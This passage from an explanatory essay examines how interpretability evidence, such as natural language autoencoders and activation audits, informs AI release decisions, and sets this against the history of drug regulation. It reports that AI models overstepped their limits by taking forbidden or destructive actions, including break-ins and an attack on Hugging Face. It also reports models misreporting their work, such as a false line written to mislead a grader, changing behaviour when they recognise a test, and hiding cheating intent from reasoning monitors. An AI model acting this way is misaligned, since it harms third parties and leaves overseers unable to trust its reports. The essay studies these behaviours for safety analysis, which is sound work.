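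Starting with two untrained copies of the model would not have worked, because the verbalizer had never received activations in place of a word and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text up to each token. This brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4 before the main training started.

Anthropic's plain-language introduction, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text", but the training objective does not guarantee this. It rewards any text from which the reconstructor can recover the numbers, even if the text is false or meaningless to a person. The two copies could in principle have developed a private code, for example by encoding information in the order of the bullet points.

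Fraser-Taliente's team tested for such a code by shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

To check that the descriptions also had something to do with behaviour, the team returned to the couplet about a carrot and a rabbit that earlier researchers had used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the end of the first line, the description for Opus 4.6 already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote it to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and called the difference between the results Δ. They then added this difference to the real activations:

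new activations = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd. The result is still causal evidence, because editing the description changed what the model wrote several words later.

### What the descriptions revealed about Opus 4.6

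Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one case, early training versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. The NLA descriptions referred to that language long before the model wrote any of it, and often before the message contained any plausible hint of it. The model seemed to persistently represent the user as a foreigner, even though the message was in English.

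This led the team to suspect a mistake in the training data. If someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, the model would have learned to guess the user's "real" language from faint clues. The researchers searched for such data and found it. This is probably the study's most useful result, because a reader can confirm the explanation without trusting the NLA.

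Another case concerned honesty. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a sum whose answer was 491 and gave it a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. An auditor could not tell from the output alone whether the model meant to deceive or had trusted its own arithmetic.

According to the descriptions, the model had computed 491 before it called the tool. References to deception appeared only when it gave the answer, so the team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to mislead anyone. An attribution graph, the kind of diagram researchers had used on Haiku, supported the account of the arithmetic. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active from the start and outweighed the feature for the tool's answer.

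The audit also looked for signs that the model recognized a test without saying so. One of Anthropic's tests places the model in a fictional company, where it learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

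The team checked these readings by changing how likely the model was to suspect a test, because nobody can observe what a model believes and there were no correct answers to compare against. It compared tests with real use, steered the model, and rewrote scenarios to make them more realistic. The measured awareness rose and fell as expected each time, even in transcripts where the model wrote almost nothing about tests.

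The measure works by sampling 50 tokens from a transcript, generating a description for each, and counting the transcript as aware if a grading model finds a reference to testing in any of them. A rule like this magnifies small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged a fraction q of descriptions, and its errors were independent, the share of innocent transcripts it flagged would be

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

The grader agreed with two of the authors on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions. If the remaining 3 per cent were all false alarms, and equally common everywhere, 78 per cent of ordinary transcripts would count as aware. In Anthropic's internal coding sessions, only 2 of 50 did, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The false alarm rate in ordinary use must therefore be well below 3 per cent, at least in coding.

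The NLAs also did well on the model with the planted objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated auditor the task the four teams had faced, and it found the root of the problem more often with an NLA than with the other tools they compared. The auditor could succeed without the training data, which removes the main doubt about the original exercise. The doubt about planted faults in general remains, since researchers made this one and knew it was there.

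Anthropic still released Opus 4.6. The findings helped the company diagnose particular faults and judge how far to trust its other tests, a more modest role than deciding whether a model is safe.

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview's system card contained Anthropic's most alarming findings from inside a model up to then, but those findings were not why Anthropic did not release it to the public.

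Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners, who could use it only for cyber defence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes this restriction largely to the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. A footnote adds that the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. By nearly every measure Anthropic had, Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had trained.

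Researchers analysed the features that were active when the model took destructive or forbidden actions. They also studied two cases in detail, one in which the model hid that it had worked around its permissions and one in which it hid that it had seen the correct answer to a task. *Section 4a*, a summary of the card's alignment chapter, reports that features for rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation were regularly active during such actions, even when nothing in the written reasoning pointed to them.

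Fraser-Taliente's team took an example from the card in which the model had to complete a programming task without using macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. An NLA's descriptions referred to a grader and described the added line as a way to mislead it. The model had written nothing about a grader or an intent to mislead, so someone reading the script could have found the false line without learning the apparent motive.

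The activation of a concealment feature is weak evidence of intent by itself, as with the deception feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, but it is a reason to read the transcript closely. Steering experiments provide better evidence, and the card includes some on evaluation awareness.

Evidence from inside the model may have had more influence on the less visible decision to allow internal use. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting employees use an early version widely. Interpretability staff took part. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. By using the model, Anthropic then found problems in its own safety processes, some of which involved the rare incidents described earlier. A day is very short for catching misbehavior that occurs twice in a million completions, though it may be enough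 to notice frequent misbehavior.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that block high-risk requests, such as those about hacking or biology, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners, without some of those safeguards. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5 because of the harm people might do with the model. Evidence about what the model's parameters contain cannot explain the restriction, since both forms share the same parameters.

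Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair nevertheless has a surprisingly long section on internals. It reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that its activations indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. It also covers grader awareness, meaning signs that the model is working out how its output will be scored. These signs became more common during training and were less common in ordinary use. Steering against grader awareness changed how the model communicated in coding tasks.

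Anthropic's assessment next changed in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, when the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models attributes the change to the incidents during cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic had monitored Mythos 5's activations in the spring, but that had not led it to raise the estimate.

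Anthropic does use evidence from inside its models in its formal reasoning about risk. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is unlikely, based partly on the alignment assessment, which includes the white-box work. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. A mistaken reading of the activations could therefore weaken a conclusion about catastrophic risk, even if no single release depended on that reading.

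Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, again as one model with different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An automated investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from the behavioural audit, and a second model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for evaluation awareness means that the internal evidence linked the audited model's suspicion that it was being tested to a definite choice it made.

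Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts. The figures for earlier models were 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). None of these figures is comparable with the 13 per cent reported for Sonnet 4.5, which was based only on what the model wrote.

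cheema's complaint is that the card gives little or no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction. The objection is a serious one. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the model misbehaved in 1 per cent of audit transcripts. If awareness had prevented misbehaviour in every one of the 43 per cent, the rate without it could be as high as 44 per cent. If awareness had only made the model more polite, the rate would still be 1 per cent. And if the model had misbehaved because it took the exercise for a harmless game, the rate could be zero. The cards for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 both describe experiments that suppress evaluation awareness, and a similar result for Mythos 5.2 would narrow this range a good deal.

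One small outside experiment suggests that the effect may be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Adding the line reduced the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34 to 7 per cent, but the share for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a few days and used a single environment, chosen because it had been revealing before, and the author has become less sure of the original interpretation. However, others can repeat the experiment because it needs no access to the models' internals.

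Outside evaluators could not check Anthropic's readings of the activations. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 through an API that showed the model's reasoning, along with benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again relied on an API and information from Anthropic. In both cases METR was judging how well the model could do AI research, for which access to the model's internals matters less. But the 43 per cent figure was produced by Anthropic's models, using the company's tools on its own transcripts, with no outside check.

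Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews system cards, doubts that any one measurement settles these decisions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he writes that the company gathers a great deal of data and then decides on "vibes" whether the model has crossed a threshold. He tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was still low. On his account, evidence from inside the model contributes to an overall judgement, and no published rule specifies what result would stop a release.

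### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI has studied the same problem mostly through models' behaviour. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests with how they behaved in similar situations during real use. In these situations, an agent working on a long task came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle.

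All six models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were behaving well for an examiner. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about what the test was measuring. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may ignore a warning that it would heed in ordinary work.

Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told a model about its evaluation. Saying that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's true purpose substantially improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. This may also help explain peralice's result, because the added line both announced a test and hinted that it was about behaviour.

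The finding is a problem for any count of evaluation awareness, including Anthropic's 43 per cent, if it does not record what the model thinks the test is for. OpenAI's method, by contrast, depends on guesses that the models write down, so it would miss any guess that stays in the activations.

Google has used model internals for a different purpose, detecting misuse. In January 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described probes that read the model's activations while it is in use and estimate whether somebody is trying to misuse it for a cyberattack. The probes need very little extra compute, because the model has already computed the activations. Probes trained on short texts did badly on very long ones, so the team had to redesign them. It got the best results for the compute used by passing doubtful cases to a language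 model. The work informed probes that Google put into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

This is level-one understanding, used as a safeguard after release rather than as evidence for the release decision. It may also be the most dependable practical use of model internals so far. A misuse probe has a narrow task, engineers can measure its errors on labelled examples, and it can work without anyone understanding how Gemini plans a cyberattack.

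Comparing the companies is difficult because the comparison rests on what each one chooses to publish. A company that publishes more about activations that reflect badly on its model may look worse than one that never examined them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is and does not test the models.

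### Reading the model's written reasoning

Most frontier models now write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading these steps is much easier than decoding activations, and outsiders can do it through an API if the developer allows access. DeepMind's team used this method to explain why Gemini had disabled a shutdown script.

There is good reason to expect monitoring a model's written reasoning to work on hard problems. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before producing each token. For longer calculations, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and a monitor can read them too.

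Reading a model's written reasoning is only a partial substitute for examining its internals, because models can leave things out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time. A model could answer these questions without much working, so the written steps may have been nearly optional.

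Monitorability is the degree to which someone can predict a model's behaviour from what it writes. One simple way to score a monitor is to multiply two rates:

score = share of bad cases flagged × share of good cases cleared

A monitor's score is the share of bad cases it catches multiplied by the share of good cases it clears, so one that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that monitors generally did better when they could see a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Anthropic ran the same evaluations on Mythos 5.

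Evidence from 2026 weakens the argument that a fixed number of layers forces models to write out their reasoning on some tasks. Anthropic described Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon, and harder to interpret. Lindsey likewise cited Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra as signs that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. As models become able to do more computation per token, fewer tasks force them to write anything down.

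Written reasoning can also be cause for concern even when it is accurate. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, cites a passage in the 5.2 system card in which Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how a training algorithm reinforces some behaviours and not others. The reasoning was visible in this case, but a model that knows how training works may also know that developers read what it writes. Cam suggests removing information about particular tests and monitoring methods from the training data, but admits that the case for this rests largely on intuition and conceptual arguments.

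Developers can make misbehaviour harder to detect by trying to train it away. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to stop writing this, but much of the cheating continued.

### Errors in the tools

Tools that read activations are useful mainly where a model's written reasoning fails, which is also where the tools' mistakes are hardest to catch. Work on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed that a sparse autoencoder's feature labels can be wrong and its dictionary incomplete, so an investigator who relies on the labels may see nothing unusual.

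NLAs avoid fixed labels, but their descriptions include invented details. Fraser-Taliente's team extracted claims from descriptions of ordinary texts and checked them against the texts. A substantial share were false, and training did not reduce that share. The descriptions were right about broad themes more often than about names or quotations. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records might identify the correct dynasty but name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

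The team also tried using the reconstructor to detect false claims in the description. Deleting a false claim should do little harm to the reconstruction. This held on average, but the results were too noisy to tell whether any single claim was true.

All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Auditors care more about claims such as "the model wants to mislead the grader", which can't be checked that way. Nobody has measured whether repeated themes are also more reliable than stray details for these claims, though it seems reasonable to trust them more. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a critical commentary, notes that the descriptions also depend on which layer the researchers examine. It recommends confirming a repeated theme independently before treating it as an audit finding, as Anthropic did with the foreign-language answers and the rigged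 calculator.

A whole audit can be tested in the same way as a single tool, by running it on a model known to be dangerous. Anthropic researchers did this in a study published in January 2026 and found that a pre-deployment audit could catch a model that sabotaged its work overtly. This is a useful minimum, but it offers much less reassurance about a model that sabotages rarely, or only when it is confident that nobody is testing it.

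The commentary on NLAs describes a further danger, which follows from Baker's experiment. If a developer rewarded a model when its activations decoded into harmless text, the model might learn to produce such activations whatever it was computing. The descriptions would then look better than ever, but Anthropic would lose the evidence it used to look beyond Mythos Preview's written reasoning.

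## Should developers have to understand a model before they release it?

In April 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that people's ignorance of how AI works was "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic also aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In September 2025, it audited a frontier model's internals before a release for the first time.

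Anthropic does not seem close to that goal. Its pre-release audits did not prepare it for the break-ins of 2026. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that auditing models for alignment was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

In 2025, Amodei thought it was too early for a law requiring companies to understand a model before releasing it, because nobody could specify what companies would have to do. He preferred requiring them to disclose how they test their models. There is some precedent for using models without understanding them, since people have relied on many things they could not explain.

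### Aspirin, ether and the steam engine

| Technology | In use from | Explanation | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 1899 | 1971: it blocks the production of prostaglandins | 72 years |
| General anaesthesia | 1846 | 1984: anaesthetics can act directly on a protein | 138 years, and still incomplete |
| Steam engine | 1712 | 1824: a theory of how much work heat can do | 112 years |

When a drug counts as understood depends on the level of explanation required, as it does for language models. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain, fever and inflammation. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain dates the explanation to 1995 in *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), and by then researchers had also worked out the structure of the enzyme that aspirin disables.

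William Morton demonstrated ether anaesthesia on a surgical patient in Boston in 1846. For much of the twentieth century, the leading theory was that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes around nerve cells. Nicholas Franks and William Lieb weakened that theory in 1984 by showing that anaesthetics can act directly on a protein. Researchers have since identified several of the proteins involved but still disagree about how the effects on them combine to cause unconsciousness.

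The steam engine is a poorer match. Thomas Newcomen's engine was working by 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the first theory of the limits of such engines in 1824, but the builders already knew why the piston moved. Steam condensed in the cylinder and left a partial vacuum, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down. The builders had designed every valve for a purpose and could usually trace a breakdown to its cause. They lacked only the general theory, and had something like a level-two explanation of the whole machine from the start.

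Amodei's claim is therefore wrong if it means that people have never before depended on something they could not explain. It is easier to defend as a claim about manufactured products. What people didn't understand about aspirin was mostly how the human body worked, and no company had built the body. With a language model, people don't understand the product itself, even though its maker can read every number in it. Amodei's footnotes mention economies and brain development as things people understand in principle but not in detail.

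Farming offers a precedent even for releasing products without understanding how they work. People bred wheat and cattle for thousands of years by selecting those with the best traits, long before anyone knew what a gene was. Training a model is similar, as Wattenberg's comparison with growing tomatoes suggests. But breeders had many generations to notice a bad trait, while ChatGPT reached a mass audience in about two months.

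### Why tests can be enough

Doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain, relying mainly on trials to judge them. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century, and lithium for decades, without knowing how either drug worked. Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that checking a system's accuracy can matter more than explaining how it produces its results. He adds that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment that makes sense in theory may still fail.

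For example, doctors used to prescribe drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients with these heartbeats were more likely to die. In a trial published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The reasoning behind the drugs was plausible, and they did suppress the irregular beats. Doctors learned that the drugs were killing people only by comparing deaths in the two groups.

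Tests can also miss the conditions under which a product does harm. A West German company began selling thalidomide in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children before the company withdrew it in 1961. Nobody had adequately tested it in pregnancy. Microsoft similarly seems not to have tested Bing Chat in the kind of two-hour conversation that later went wrong.

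The United States responded by demanding better tests. A 1962 law required companies to show through controlled trials that a drug works, but not to explain how. In 1998 the regulator approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. Doctors then managed the known risk of birth defects for 12 years before researchers identified a main cause, a protein that the drug binds to, in 2010.

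Maya Krishnan (2020) argues more generally in *Against Interpretability* that people use "interpretability" to mean several different things, and that they want it as a means to other ends, such as preventing discrimination. There is often a more direct way to achieve those ends. For example, someone worried about discrimination can examine the training data and compare outcomes for different groups.

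The AI incidents of 2023 to 2026 partly support Krishnan's view, because simple precautions would probably have prevented some of them. But her approach works only when people know which outcome they are worried about, and several of these incidents surprised the companies.

### What an explanation adds

Explaining how a model works can reveal a fault that doesn't show up in the available test data. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute), discusses a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions were based partly on treatment that had already begun.

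Anyone who had checked what the tool relied on could have found the fault before any hospital used it. A hospital trial would also have exposed it, and an outside evaluation eventually did, but that check would have cost less and found it sooner.

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) compares COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences. COMPAS can use more than 130 pieces of information, yet the rules predict new arrests about as accurately, and a defendant can check them by hand. Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

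Rudin's rule is a good one for decisions based on a table of facts, such as whether to grant a loan. It hardly restricts chat assistants, because nobody has a readable set of rules that can hold a conversation. Rudin also warns that a separate explanation of a black box cannot match it perfectly, because an explanation that did could replace the model. The attribution graphs and text descriptions that researchers produce for Claude have the same weakness, and an auditor may not know in which cases they are wrong.

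Zittrain is more concerned about what happens when unexplained systems accumulate. He calls the gap between knowing that something works and knowing why "intellectual debt". Taking on some of it is often sensible, as it was with aspirin. The trouble comes when several such systems interact. With n unexplained drugs, the number of pairs to test for harmful interactions is

n(n − 1)/2

Ten drugs make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and larger combinations can matter too. Understanding how the drugs work reduces the testing needed. A doctor who knows that aspirin makes blood less likely to clot has reason to be careful about combining it with other drugs that do the same, even before anyone runs a trial of the pair.

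AI agents already interact in ways that tests of a single agent would miss. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. According to Axios, investigators found that one agent recognised in its written reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, but carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it". Testing that agent alone would have removed its second stated reason. But investigators learned this by reading what the agent wrote, so they did not need an account of its internals.

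### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Aspirin contains the same molecule today as it did in 1899, so more than a century of experience applies to it. By contrast, Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. Evidence about one version applies to the next only as far as the two behave alike, and peralice's experiment suggests that Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 sometimes behave differently.

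Explanations go out of date for the same reason. If it takes a few hours to understand how a model processes one short prompt, and the company replaces the model two months later, researchers may never catch up. Frequent releases weaken the case for trusting past performance without making it easier to rely on knowledge of the model's mechanisms instead. Language models do have one advantage over drugs, which is that a developer can replace a faulty model for all its users within about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

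Regulators also approve drugs for particular medical conditions, at particular doses. London defends black boxes, but he similarly wants regulators to limit machine learning systems to the specific tasks for which somebody has verified their accuracy. A tool that looks for tumours on scans can meet that requirement, but a chat assistant that answers questions about tax, grief and explosives cannot. His argument thus supports unexplained models in narrow roles much more than it supports most releases since 2020.

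The most important difference between testing a drug and testing a language model is that the model may recognise the test and change its behaviour, which makes a good result harder to trust. A drug cannot recognise a trial, though patients can, which is why researchers hide from them who is getting the real drug.

More realistic tests can expose a product that recognises tests, as happened with Volkswagen's diesel cars. Volkswagen programmed them to recognise a laboratory emissions test and to control their pollution fully only then. US regulators announced in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving the cars, without reading the software. But a running car emits exhaust continuously, so a few weeks of driving was enough. A model that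 misbehaves twice in a million uses, and only when it detects no sign of a test, would be much harder to catch this way.

### Three rules applied to past releases

Suppose that since 2020 developers had needed one of three kinds of evidence before releasing a model to the public:

- good results in behavioural tests
- an account, based on the model's internals, of the behaviours that matter for safety
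- a full explanation of the model.

The table shows estimates of how much longer the public would have waited for six releases. The figures for a full explanation cover the time up to early December 2026 and are still growing.

| Release | Behavioural tests | Internal account | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, June 2020 | No delay | At least 3 years 11 months | 6 years 5 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | No delay | At least 17 months | 4 years |
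| GPT-4, March 2023 | Perhaps some weeks | At least 15 months | 3 years 8 months |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, March 2024 | No delay | At least 11 weeks | 2 years 9 months |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, October 2024 | No delay | At least 5 months | 2 years 1 month |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | No delay | None, on a lenient reading | 1 year 2 months |

For GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the middle figure covers the time up to May 2024, when researchers first published a large dictionary of features for a commercial model. The other figures end at the first substantial account of each model. They are minimums because those accounts included little about how the model would behave in a dangerous situation.

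A rule based on behavioural tests would have changed release dates the least, because developers were already running such tests. The exception is GPT-4, which OpenAI released before ARC could test and fine-tune the final version. This kind of evidence is also getting faster to gather. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that an automated system attacked the company's biological weapons classifiers at least as successfully as the best human entrant in all 24 comparisons. The system took one or two days, while the competitions for human attackers took weeks or months.

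A rule requiring tests before release could have caught Bing Chat's hostility and GPT-4o's flattery, but only if it had required testing in long conversations and testing for sycophancy. A regulator in 2023 would probably have been no better than Microsoft at guessing which tests were needed. The rule would work better if regulators added a test for each new fault and required every later model from every company to pass it.

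Requiring developers to explain how a model works inside before releasing it would have delayed GPT-3 by years, and it is not clear that users would have been safer. Microsoft could not have foreseen Bing Chat's problems in early 2023 with any known method. OpenAI might conceivably have found a sign of sycophancy in GPT-4o's activations, but simply testing its replies would have been easier. The best argument for the requirement comes from later models. Anthropic used interpretability tools to trace Opus 4.6's foreign-language answers to mistranslated training data, and to find that some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognising a test.

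The rule would also need to specify which findings block a release. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic attributed the break-ins partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and said its earlier system cards had described both. Its monitoring of Mythos 5's activations had also indicated that the model represented some of its actions as transgressive. Anthropic had much of the relevant evidence and released the model anyway, so a rule that only required it to produce an account would have made no difference.

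Requiring a full explanation of a model before release would have prevented every known fault in released models, but only because no model could have been released. Even on Amodei's forecast, developers would have to wait until at least 2030, and the "MRI" he predicts would detect a wide range of problems without explaining the whole model. The same standard in medicine would have kept aspirin off the market until at least 1971, and surgeons would still be operating without ether or its successors. Somebody who thinks that advanced AI could kill everyone might accept this standard, but it seems far too strict for the models released so far.

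The rules would also have changed the research, so these delays are not forecasts. Outside researchers traced their first detailed circuit in GPT-2 because OpenAI had released it, and under a ban they would not have had that model. But a company that could not release a valuable product because of the rule would have had a strong reason to hire more interpretability researchers. It is hard to guess which effect would have been larger.

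All three rules also apply too late. The four break-ins and the attack on Hugging Face happened while companies were testing their models, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police came from Anthropic's internal use of Haiku 4.5. A rule about public release would not have prevented any of these incidents, no matter what evidence it required.

Behavioural tests seem the better general requirement, starting before a company uses a model internally. An explanation of how the model works inside is worth requiring where tests are weakest, such as when a model may be hiding its reasons or behaving differently because it is being tested. For now, this kind of evidence should be grounds for delaying a model but not for approving one, because a worrying sign in the activations justifies more investigation, but finding none proves little.

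### Limiting what an unexplained model can do

A developer who cannot explain a model can still restrict it. Google did this with BERT by making it one signal among many. The drawback is that the model can improve the product only within the limits that engineers set. This approach suits many business uses, though not chatbots. A bank, for example, could let a model sort customers' letters while a conventional program decides who gets a refund.

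Releasing a model in stages limits how many people meet a fault before the developer does. The formula for clean tests gives a rough idea of the risk. If a stage of n uses produces no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3/n. If the next stage is ten times as large, the expected number of failures in it is at most about

10n × 3/n = 30

The result is the same whether n is a thousand or a million. Thirty failures might be acceptable if they are rude replies, but not if they are deleted databases. A developer who only doubles the number of uses at each stage should expect at most about six failures. Growing from a thousand uses to a billion would then take 20 stages instead of 6, which adds 14 weeks if each stage lasts a week.

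The calculation works only if people use the model in similar ways at every stage and somebody notices the failures. GPT-3's approved customers were not typical of the public, so their experience was a poor guide to what ChatGPT's users would do.

The evidence a developer needs could also depend on what the model is allowed to do. Ordinary tests might be enough for a chat model. An agent that can spend money or delete files might reasonably require long trials in realistic surroundings, live monitoring and some evidence from the model's internals. But customers build agents from general-purpose models, so the developer often doesn't know how high the stakes will be. The developer could instead attach the stricter requirements to particular permissions, for instance by letting only approved customers connect the model to a payment system.

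### Waiting periods

Any of these precautions takes time, and companies fear that a competitor will use that time to get ahead. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, about this problem. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

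Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma: every laboratory might prefer that they all slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. Pressure to resolve the dilemma grew after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

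In 2025 Amodei doubted that companies could slow down at all, even within democratic countries, and compared it to stopping a freight train with a toe. On 30 November 2026 he asked for laws to slow them down. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well people can look inside it, but his five principles for legislation do not require developers to explain a model's internals before they release it.

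Under this plan, companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, stages that rules about public release don't cover. Governments or licensed testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Companies could not proceed with models that reached certain levels of capability unless safety and security improved to match. Parekh (2026), who writes an investors' newsletter on AI, observes that the plan comes close to requiring a licence to train, because an agency could stop a training run before the model was finished.

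The remaining principle is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work. The wait applies only to using the model to build its successor, so the public could in theory get the model before the wait ends.

The earlier incidents give some idea of what such periods could achieve:

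| Event | Time it took |
|---|---|
| OpenAI recognises the GPT-4o fault | About 3 days |
| Anthropic publishes a feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet | 11 weeks |
| The police learn of Haiku 4.5's false tip | 81 days |
| Researchers publish partial circuits for Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 months |
| Anthropic finds the Opus 4.6 break-in | About 7 months |

A 14-day wait would have been long enough to find only the GPT-4o fault, and OpenAI found that one because millions of people were using the update. A company that leaves a model alone for two weeks will learn nothing. A 90-day wait would have been long enough for the feature dictionary and the false tip, but not for the Haiku circuits or the discovery of the Opus 4.6 break-in. People would probably find these things sooner if a deadline gave them a reason to search, so the length of the wait matters less than what the company has to do during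 it.

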